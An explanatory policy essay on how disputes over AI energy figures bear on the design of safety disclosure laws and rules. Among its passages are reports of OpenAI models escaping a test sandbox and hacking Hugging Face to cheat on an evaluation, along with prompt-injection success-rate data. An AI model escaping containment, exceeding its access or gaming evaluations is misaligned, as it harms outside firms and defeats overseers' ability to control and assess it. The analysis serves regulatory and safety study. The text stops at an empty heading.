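# What disputes over AI energy accounting teach about designing safety disclosure rules

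## Energy figures, safety reports and how disclosure is gamed

Disclosure rules for artificial intelligence set out which facts companies must report about the AI models they build, in what form, to whom and with what checks. A set of such rules is a disclosure regime, whether a legislature imposes it or companies adopt it voluntarily. Companies report, among other things, how much energy their models use and how much harm the models could do.

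Energy should be easier to report than safety because it is a physical quantity with an agreed unit, and data centres are full of meters. Even so, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that published estimates for similar AI tasks differed by an order of magnitude, and traced the gap to disagreement over which activities to count. Safety has no unit, no instrument measures how dangerous a model is, and a developer's safety report rests largely on tests that the developer chose. Anyone drafting a rule for safety reports can expect most of the disputes that energy figures have provoked, as well as some that measurement would settle for energy but cannot settle for safety.

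### What companies report about energy

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, needs computation at two stages. Training produces the model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A figure for the energy of one request refers to inference.

The text a user types in is a prompt. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and the length of a request in tokens largely decides its cost. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, calculate the computing energy of a single request this way:

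energy = (power ÷ 3,600) × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token)

Power is in watts and time is in seconds, so dividing by 3,600 converts the result to watt-hours. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a device drawing one watt uses in an hour. A 100-watt television uses a quarter of a watt-hour in nine seconds. By this formula, a long answer uses more energy than a short one on the same machine. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can use far more.

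Every such figure has a measurement boundary, which defines the activities it counts. A narrow boundary might include only the specialised chips that run the model. A wider one, like Google's, adds the ordinary processors beside them, idle machines kept in reserve, and the building's cooling. Cooling and other overhead are usually included using power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.1 means the building uses 10% more energy than its computers do.

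Some companies instead report carbon emissions in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a common unit for all greenhouse gases. The same electricity can produce two different carbon figures, because location-based emissions reflect the local grid's actual power mix, while market-based emissions credit the company for the clean energy it buys.

The table below gives the main published figures. OpenAI's comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The French developer Mistral AI produced its figure with the French environment agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. Garland and Heneghan cite the Microsoft figure. Elsworth and colleagues collected three of the outside estimates, which come from the researcher Alex de Vries, the research group Epoch AI and the footprint calculator EcoLogits. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov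 and colleagues, 2026) contains the highest estimate, which is for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Who reported it | Figure | What the number describes | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | Average ChatGPT query | None |
| Google | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt in Gemini Apps, May 2025 | Yes, measurements on its own machines |
| Microsoft Research | 0.31 Wh | Median query | Yes, a model with stated assumptions |
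| Mistral AI | 1.14 g CO2e | A typical 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat | Peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment |
| Epoch AI (outside estimate) | 0.3 Wh | Typical ChatGPT prompt, assuming the GPT-4o model | Yes, a calculation from assumptions |
| Alex de Vries (outside estimate) | About 3 Wh | One GPT-3.5 prompt | Yes, a calculation from assumptions |
| EcoLogits (outside estimate) | 1.83 to 6.95 Wh | A request with a 50-token answer | Yes, a statistical model |
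| Outside estimate for GPT-5 | 18 Wh | Average for a prompt of 1,000 tokens | Third-party estimate from proxies |

### What companies report about safety

The basic safety document is the model card, or system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, the tests it went through, its risks and its safeguards. Regulators care most about the capability results, which show how the model did on tests of dangerous skills, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without supervision.

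A safety framework is more general than a card. It is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Frameworks differ between companies, and critics dispute how much they commit developers to, but several laws now build on them.

Those laws also need a way to decide who must report, and most of them use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running without a break would take roughly four months. Energy law also uses thresholds. Ebert and colleagues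 describe a European directive that requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report to a central database. Crossing either threshold only triggers the duty to report and does not show that anything is wrong.

### The safety disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force the longest of the American laws. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions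 on them.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must add to their transparency reports a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can meet the reporting duty with an ordinary model card, and the statute does not prescribe a test, unit or statistic for the results.

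*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

New York and Illinois have followed California closely, but neither law is in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. That law also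 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its framework duties and its main new requirement, a yearly audit by an independent third party, do not begin until January 1, 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Audits are one source of assurance, which is an independent party's stated degree of confidence that a report is correct.

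The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2, 2025, it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission of them and must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, which the Act calls systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Providers must also document how much energy they used to train their models. Ebert and colleagues point out that this information goes only to authorities bound by confidentiality, and that the Act's text leaves out the energy used for inference.

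The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6, 2026 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

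### Five problems that go by the name of gaming

People who distrust a company's figures often accuse it of gaming them. "Gaming" can mean at least five different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The simplest way to game disclosure is to report a false figure or test result. For example, a company might publish 0.3 Wh per request when its meters showed 0.5 Wh, or a developer might report that a model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge when it had passed. An auditor with access to the raw records could catch either.

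Selective disclosure is harder to catch because every number in it is true. The company picks figures that make the whole look better than it is. For example, it might report the energy used by a typical prompt and leave out the heavy ones. Garland and Heneghan modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most energy-hungry tenth of requests drew about 60% of the electricity. A university that multiplied a typical figure by the number of prompts its people typed would miss about 70% of its demand at present levels of use, and 93% in a high-use scenario for 2030. Those percentages are rough because they depend on an assumed mix of tasks. The skew itself is not in much doubt, since Elsworth and colleagues found it in Google's own data. A company could do the same in a safety report by publishing test results for a model with its safeguards switched on and omitting the results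 for the same model without them.

Two figures can each be sound and still not be comparable. OpenAI's 0.34 Wh is an average with no stated measurement boundary, while Google's 0.24 Wh is a median with a published one. Elsworth and colleagues say OpenAI's number can't be compared with others because the company didn't explain it. Ebert and colleagues similarly criticize Google and Mistral for not disclosing their total usage or describing their representative prompts. Safety test results can have the same problem. If one developer gives its model a single try at each task in a hacking test and another allows ten, the same model could score 20% in one report and about 89% in the other, assuming the tries are independent.

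A company can also report accurately but change the system being measured so that only the score improves. This is easy with PUE. Suppose a data centre's computers use 100 units of energy and its cooling and other overhead use 30, for a PUE of 1.30. If the operator replaces some of the building's fans with fans inside the computers, moving 10 units from overhead to computing, the PUE falls to 130 ÷ 110, or 1.18, even though total consumption has not changed. Similarly, a developer could train a model to refuse the questions in a well-known biological hazard test while it still revealed the same knowledge in answer to differently worded questions. A change that improves the score isn't gaming if it also improves the thing people care about. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly through more efficient models, and encouraging that sort of improvement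 is a good reason to measure.

A company can also disclose nothing, which can spare it criticism because researchers have much less to examine than when it publishes a method. Ebert and colleagues found no official energy figures for reasoning models, even though such models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning in the AI Energy Score, a benchmark that two of them helped to create. The law also allows companies to keep some safety information from the public. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, but for a model that stays inside the company, a large developer need only send the state confidential summaries of the risks.

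A misleading figure does not prove that anyone meant to mislead. Google says it prefers a median because a few very heavy prompts distort an average, which is a respectable statistical argument even though the median is also smaller. Readers can also misinterpret a figure on their own. Garland and Heneghan cite a Washington Post article that used the energy of a median query to conclude that a hundred questions to a chatbot use about as much electricity as heating a burrito. The calculation holds only if the median query uses as much energy as the average one, but a few very heavy requests raise the average above the median.

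SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's text has the same exemption. The ban should therefore cover deliberate falsehoods, and perhaps the worst cases of selective disclosure. It would probably not apply to the two developers with the one-try and ten-try hacking scores, since each could have reported its score in good faith. To make their results comparable, a rule would have to fix the number of tries before either developer ran the test.

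## Deciding which activities the report must cover

Before a rule can fix how companies measure something, it has to fix which of their activities the measurement includes.

### Google's wide and narrow totals

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the energy use of Google's Gemini assistant with two boundaries. The wider one gave 0.24 Wh, the figure Google reports for its median prompt. The narrower one, designed to resemble earlier studies, gave 0.10 Wh. Most of those studies counted mainly the AI chips.

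| Component | Narrow method | Wide method |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | Not counted | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | Not counted | 0.02 Wh |
| Building overhead, such as cooling | Not counted | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.10 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

To get the wide total, they listed every model behind the assistant, including supporting models that rank answers and route prompts, and found the machines that ran them. They then took power readings from those machines and calculated:

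energy per prompt = (machine power × hours assigned to the model × PUE, added up over all machines) ÷ number of prompts

The energy total should include idle machines because Google keeps them ready for traffic surges and breakdowns. Without them, the assistant would be slower and less reliable.

The two totals differ by 0.14 Wh, and the missing components explain only 0.10 Wh of that. The other 0.04 Wh comes from sampling, because for the narrow method Elsworth and colleagues used only the most efficient tenth of data centres, where the chips needed 0.10 Wh per prompt instead of 0.14 Wh. A rule therefore has to specify which sites to count as well as which equipment. If it said only "count the chips", a company could comply and still cut its figure by nearly 30% by reporting only its most efficient sites.

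Similar choices affect measurements by outside researchers. Elsworth and colleagues compared two earlier methods that researchers had applied to the same model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One implied about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (roughly 1.7 Wh per prompt), and the other about 3,600 (roughly 0.28 Wh per prompt).

Even Google's wide boundary excludes the external networks that carry prompts to Google, users' phones and laptops, data storage, and all of training. It also excludes the network inside the data centre, whose energy use Google estimates to be negligible for a text prompt. Google says it excluded external networks and users' devices because it does not control them. That reason can't apply to training, which Google does control and leaves to future work. This is reasonable in a study of inference, but the result covers only part of Gemini's total energy use. Because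 Google published its reasons, readers can at least see that some are stronger than others.

### Final training runs and the work before them

When developers publish any training figures, they usually cover only the final run, which produces the released model. This leaves out earlier small-scale tests, failed runs, and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes.

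In an older example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote in the introduction to its technical report that this sum covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. The abstract, however, gives the same number of chip-hours for the model's "full training" and does not mention the exclusion. Anyone who read only the abstract would have had no reason to suspect that the figure was partial.

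*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) accounts for the whole development of Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Development used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, and experiments, failed runs and ablations took 82.2% of the computing. If energy use was roughly proportional to computing, the remaining 17.8% used about 2.2 gigawatt-hours, and a report covering only that part would have left out more than four-fifths of the energy.

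Morrison compares development's 82.2% share of the total with about 50% in earlier work and calls the difference a 65% increase. But the two percentages seem to have different denominators. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) put the impact of development at about half *that of training*, which is about a third of the two combined. Measured as a share of the total, development rose from about a third to more than four-fifths, a much steeper rise than 65%. A rule that requires disclosure of "the share of energy used in development" therefore has to specify the denominator.

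The figures for OpenAI need similar care. Ebert and colleagues report that the final training run took 5.7% of the company's 2024 compute budget, while research and development took 64.5%. Their figures rely on an Epoch AI estimate of spending rather than energy use. Epoch AI based that estimate on press accounts of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year.

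Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch later compared OpenAI with two smaller companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion the company spent on computing for research and development. Including the $1.8 billion it spent on inference lowers those runs' share to about 7% of all compute spending. The 5.7% figure is therefore probably the share of the largest run alone, which produced GPT-4.5.

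At the smaller companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of research and development spending. AI companies rarely publish that spending, but these two disclosed it in order to sell shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu warn that their estimates have wide error bars. Spending figures may also overstate experiments' share of computing, since chips tend to sit idle more during research than during a final run.

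Still, the final run accounted for a minority of spending at all three companies, and its share varied too much for a standard correction. Multiplying the final run's cost by about four would give MiniMax's total, but OpenAI's would require a factor of ten. A standard correction works somewhat better for inference. When MIT Technology Review had an energy figure for the chips alone, it doubled that figure to cover everything else, and Google's measurements later implied a factor of 1.72. For training, a rule has to require companies to report the total directly. Whether experiments should also count towards a legal compute threshold is a separate question, because a threshold determines who must report rather than what the report includes.

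### The inference gap in European law

The energy duty for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act covers training but not inference, which is nearly the opposite of the boundary in Google's paper. Ebert and colleagues found that, for systems the Act classes as high-risk, it requires documentation of computing but not energy.

The Code of Practice partly fills the gap by adding the amount of computing used for inference. But the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can leave at any time and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. It would have a decent legal argument for doing so, because the drafters of the Code based the inference requirement on a passage in the Act about a model's "process for development", and answering users' questions is not obviously part of developing a model. *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a legal paper, offers an interpretation of the Act that would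 include inference, though no provider can be sure that a court would accept it. The paper also recommends that companies report cumulative energy at the level of the server.

The Act also lets providers estimate a model's energy consumption from the computing resources used if they do not know the actual figure, according to the law firm White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*. Providers of models launched before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

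How much the gap matters depends on the company. Ebert and colleagues argue that inference often exceeds training in cumulative resource use, which is plausible for a model that hundreds of millions of people use every day. But by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent less on inference in 2024 ($1.8 billion) than on research and development ($5 billion). The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. A rule that covers only training or only inference will miss a large amount of energy use at some companies. The gap in the European rules came from a general phrase, so drafters would do better to name the activities they want to cover, including failed runs and experiments.

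### Testing and internal use

Safety disclosure rules must specify whether a report covers only the models a company releases, or also what happens while the company trains them, tests them and uses them internally. Under SB 53, only the release of a model triggers a public transparency report.

A rule that requires disclosure only at release can miss harm that happens earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. This happened before any public release, so a model card published at launch would have come too late to warn Hugging Face.

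The comparison with energy is weak here because the amount of activity at a stage is a much poorer guide to its danger than to its energy use. Google could reasonably leave out the network inside its data centres because it used negligible energy, and a meter reading could have corrected that estimate if it was wrong. Testing might account for a tiny part of all the work a model ever does, yet the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. The risks of training, testing and release also can't be added together, so a company can't state that its safety report covers 90% of the risk.

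In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to maintain stronger security throughout development. SB 53 already requires companies to alert the state within 15 days when a loss of control over a model leads to injury or damage, and within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a company that does not monitor its tests may never learn that it has an incident to report.

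OpenAI said that tighter security for its own training and evaluation had taken substantial engineering work and meaningful amounts of computing, and had delayed research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller ones. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs. Kimura also said that the protections might be necessary anyway. His objection is strongest if California applies the new duties to every developer, and much weaker if it applies them only to those above the $500 million in revenue that already triggers SB 53's heavier requirements.

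European law may not cover tests of a model's hacking skills. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. Stanciuc's report that the Commission may soon open formal investigations suggests that officials either disagree or want to find out whether the exemption applies. Some exemption is reasonable, since few people would want a university to report every experiment. But a large developer's test of a powerful model's hacking skills is also research, and it can harm outsiders in a way that most research can't.

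A drafter could set the boundary separately for each kind of risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does something like this for safeguards. When a model reaches a dangerous capability that outsiders could misuse, such as help with weapons, Google requires safeguards on its use only before external deployment. When the danger is that the model could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment". In both cases Google separately requires adequate security against theft of and tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The distinction makes sense because outsiders need access to a model to misuse it, while a model that works against its developer's instructions can do damage from inside the company. A reporting rule could use the same division, but it would have to define "high-risk",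 which Google leaves to its own judgment.

### When an update counts as a new model

Developers keep changing models after they release them, and the old test results eventually stop describing the product. Google faced a dispute about this in February 2026 over Deep Think, an optional mode that improves its Gemini models' performance on complex problems. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version then in force, Google promised a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

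The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thinks Google evaded that promise. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On February 12, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google's benchmark notes, ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified its ARC-AGI-2 results. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, Google added that it had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

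A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for the new model. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation.

Google's position has some support. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, and the later card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro. The score comparison may also exaggerate the update's effect. Gallagher gives 31.1% as Gemini 3 Pro's score, so if that run did not use Deep Think, part of the jump came from Deep Think rather than the update.

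Google had, however, published a separate model card for the previous Deep Think, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The Decoder reported that this card described a comprehensive safety review under the company's framework. The evaluations in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which focused on Deep Think mode, also showed that the new model was more capable. It averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, where scores are relative to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, and its hacking abilities had increased. It did not reach any of the capability levels that Google considers critical, so the results support the claim that Deep Think was safe to launch. But the evaluations that Google first cited understated what Deep Think could do if it was already running on the new model.

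Google revised the relevant rule in April 2026, possibly for unrelated reasons. The 2025 framework required a further assessment after any material increase in performance, because such an increase might undermine the case for considering the model's risks acceptable. The 2026 version turns that reason into a second condition, so an update needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable *and* Google believes that the increase could undermine the earlier case. The new text is more specific about procedure, with a check for material changes after each round of post-training, but it also gives Google another point at which it can decide that no new assessment is necessary. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the revision an improvement overall but criticizes the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment.

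Energy figures, like safety assessments, go out of date. Google's fell 33-fold in a year. A company that already meters its machines can easily recalculate an energy figure, but a new safety assessment requires rerunning the tests and interpreting the results, so developers have more reason to argue that the old assessment still applies.

### Writing the boundary into a rule

The most direct approach is a fixed list of stages that every report must cover. For energy, the list could include experiments, failed runs, the final run and inference, with chips, supporting hardware, idle machines and building overhead counted at each stage. For safety, it could include training, testing, internal use and release. A fixed list would make reports much easier to compare, but it would need regular revision because methods change. Morrison found that unreported energy use was growing quickly as developers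 added more stages after initial training. A list written around initial training alone would already miss much of that work.

A fixed list of activities also creates extra work. One experiment may inform several models, so companies would need a common method for dividing its energy use among them. A fixed list for safety would add work because a developer may save many intermediate copies of a model and could not run every dangerous-capability test on each. A rule could require less at the early stages, such as a record of serious incidents during training and testing, and require full capability results only for models that the company uses internally or releases.

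Another approach lets each company choose its boundary but makes it publish what it left out and why. This places little burden on companies, and Google's paper shows that it can work well. The rule could also stay the same when the technology changes. However, reports would be harder to compare, because each company could choose the boundary that makes it look best, and a reason such as "future work" would satisfy a weak rule. A stronger version would require a rough size for every exclusion, as Google gave for the network inside its data centres. Safety exclusions have no size, so a company would instead have to describe what harm could occur at the excluded stage and whether any incident had already happened there. DeepSeek's report is a good argument for requiring the exclusions to appear beside the headline figure.

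Both approaches still need a rule for updates. Requiring new tests after every change would leave no gaps but would slow down routine fixes, including those to safeguards. Letting the developer decide takes little effort and uses experts' knowledge, but outsiders can't easily check the decision. A fixed trigger, such as a rise of ten points on a named test, is easy to check, and the new Deep Think would very probably have exceeded it. But a reasoning test does not measure danger, so a model could become much better at hacking without scoring higher. A developer could also split a large improvement into updates that each stayed below the limit. To prevent that, the rule should compare each update with the last version that went through a full assessment, as Google's 2026 framework does.

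Whatever event triggers a report, a rule could require developers to state with each release exactly which version they tested and what has changed since. This would take almost no extra work because developers already need to know which version they are running. In February 2026, such a rule would have required Google to state publicly which model Deep Think was using, without requiring any new tests.

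## Choosing the statistic that is reported

A company that has measured everything inside the boundary may have billions of readings, which it must reduce to a few usable figures. Google reduced its energy readings to a median. Developers usually reduce a capability test to the percentage of tasks a model got right. Either figure can be accurate and still leave out what a regulator most needs to know.

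### How Google calculates its median

The median energy of a set of prompts is normally the energy of the middle prompt when they are ranked by energy. For Google's 0.24 Wh figure, Elsworth and colleagues instead calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini assistant and ranked the models by that average. They then added up the models' shares of the day's prompts, in that order, until they reached 50%. Google's figure is the average for the model that brought the total to 50%.

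Google did not want prompts that use a lot of energy to distort its figure. These include very long prompts and prompts that run on models with spare capacity. They vary a lot over time, so an average would rise and fall with them. A median is a good choice for showing how much energy an ordinary prompt uses. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton calls the method pragmatic but thinks reporting percentiles and energy per token would make the results easier to compare.

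The method has a weakness. Suppose an assistant uses three models, and over a year a tenth of all prompts moves from the medium model to the small one.

| | Energy per prompt | Share of prompts, year 1 | Share of prompts, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.2 Wh | 45% | 55% |
| Medium model | 1 Wh | 45% | 35% |
| Large model | 10 Wh | 10% | 10% |
| **Median, by Google's method** | | **1 Wh** | **0.2 Wh** |
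| **Mean** | | **1.54 Wh** | **1.46 Wh** |

The median falls by 80% and the mean by 5%, although no model has become more efficient. The large model uses about two-thirds of the energy in both years, but the median would not change if that model used 100 Wh per prompt instead of 10.

Google claims that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to improvements in the models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to better use of the machines. They list distillation among the likely causes. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, such as Gemini Flash, that takes less computing to run. Moving ordinary prompts to a smaller model saves energy, but if the median prompt moved from a larger model to a smaller one during the year, the median could have fallen much further than the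 mean.

The paper doesn't show whether this happened, because Google did not publish each model's average energy per prompt or its share of prompts. The claim implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than twice de Vries's estimate for GPT-3.5. Gemini may have been inefficient at first, or the median prompt may have run on an energy-intensive model.

The 33-fold fall is good evidence that the median prompt in Google's ranking needed far less energy than a year earlier, but not that the average prompt improved as much or that Gemini's total energy use fell. The figure also covers only text, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) points out, so a boom in video generation would not change it. Google could publish a mean without measuring anything new, since it already has the energy use and the number of prompts for every model.

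### From a typical prompt to a total

Garland and Heneghan based their findings about universities on a simulation that first estimates the energy used by single requests. The requests cover six kinds of task, from general chat to deep problem solving. The simulation draws the length of each request and answer at random from a distribution in which a few are very long, then calculates how much energy the request would need on four hypothetical models. The designs of these models resemble published ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

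The simulation then scales these requests up to a university with 20,000 students. It varies how many students and staff use AI each week, how many messages they send and how often a message sets off further requests. For example, an AI agent may call a model several times to plan a task, search for information and interpret the results, while the user sees only one prompt.

The median request used 0.297 Wh, while the mean was 0.797 Wh. Deep problem-solving requests averaged 5.5 Wh, about 20 times as much as general chat. The top 1% of requests used 23% of the electricity.

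The estimate for the whole university was 17.3 megawatt-hours a year at present levels of use. Multiplying the median by the 17.2 million messages that people typed gives only 5.1 megawatt-hours, which is too low by a factor of about 3.4. Using the mean instead gives 13.7 megawatt-hours and removes most of the error. The rest comes from requests that users never see and from differences in the mix of tasks.

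The shortfall is larger in the 2030 scenario, where agents' requests use 78% of the electricity. Even multiplying today's mean by the number of all requests, visible or not, gives only 39% of the total, because agents' requests use much more electricity than today's average request. A mean is therefore reliable only for the mix of tasks it was calculated from.

All of these results come from a model with an assumed mix of tasks, so they are much better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size, and 3.4 is not a reliable correction factor. Garland and Heneghan checked their simulation against measured processing speeds, and 12 of 13 test cases came within a factor of two, but this check did not test the assumed mix of tasks. The simulated median is close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which supports the middle of the distribution but not the heavy end. The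 estimate for the university ranges from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours.

Calculating total energy use also requires the number of requests. Ebert and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day. If each request used 0.34 Wh, OpenAI's figure, the yearly total would match the electricity use of about 30,000 American homes. At 18 Wh, an outside estimate for GPT-5, it would match that of about 1.6 million homes.

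When companies publish no energy totals, critics have to estimate them. Ebert and colleagues multiplied Google's median energy per prompt by an estimated 5 trillion searches a year, assuming that every search used Gemini, and concluded that the energy used by search had risen six-fold since 2009. Their own inputs give a rise of about five-fold, and a median is the wrong statistic for estimating a total. Google counted its prompts to calculate its per-prompt figure but did not publish the count. Such omissions are common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies and found that usage was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

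### One attempt or a hundred

Safety results depend heavily on the number of attempts. If an attack works with probability p and each attempt is independent of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Software can make that many attempts automatically, so they may take very little effort.

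The best published data concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan on a model Anthropic released in 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

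The formula would have predicted 38% after ten attempts, which is close, and 99% after a hundred, which is badly wrong, probably because some of the test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Somebody has to run the repeated attempts, so a rule can't require only the rate for one attempt and leave readers to calculate the rest.

The setting in which a success rate is measured matters as much as the rate itself. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic broke down its results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, and Anthropic could truthfully have published only that result. But when the model was operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

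Even a success rate reported with the number of attempts can be ambiguous. According to the software company WorkOS, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an attacker given 100 attempts per environment had a 1% success rate against Opus 4.5 in a web browser. This could mean that 1% of all attempts succeeded, or that 1% of environments were breached at least once in 100 attempts, which would be far more reassuring. A report should state whether its rate is a share of attempts or of environments.

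A result of zero should also be reported with its sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, since real attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. Even if they were, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

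Few developers give this much detail. In a 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt-injection success rates at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no such results for its Gemini 3 models. Anyone who compared Anthropic's rate after 100 attempts with a competitor's single score would conclude that Anthropic's model was less safe, even if it was safer. As long as developers can choose how many attempts to report, the developer that discloses the most detail may look the least safe.

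### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

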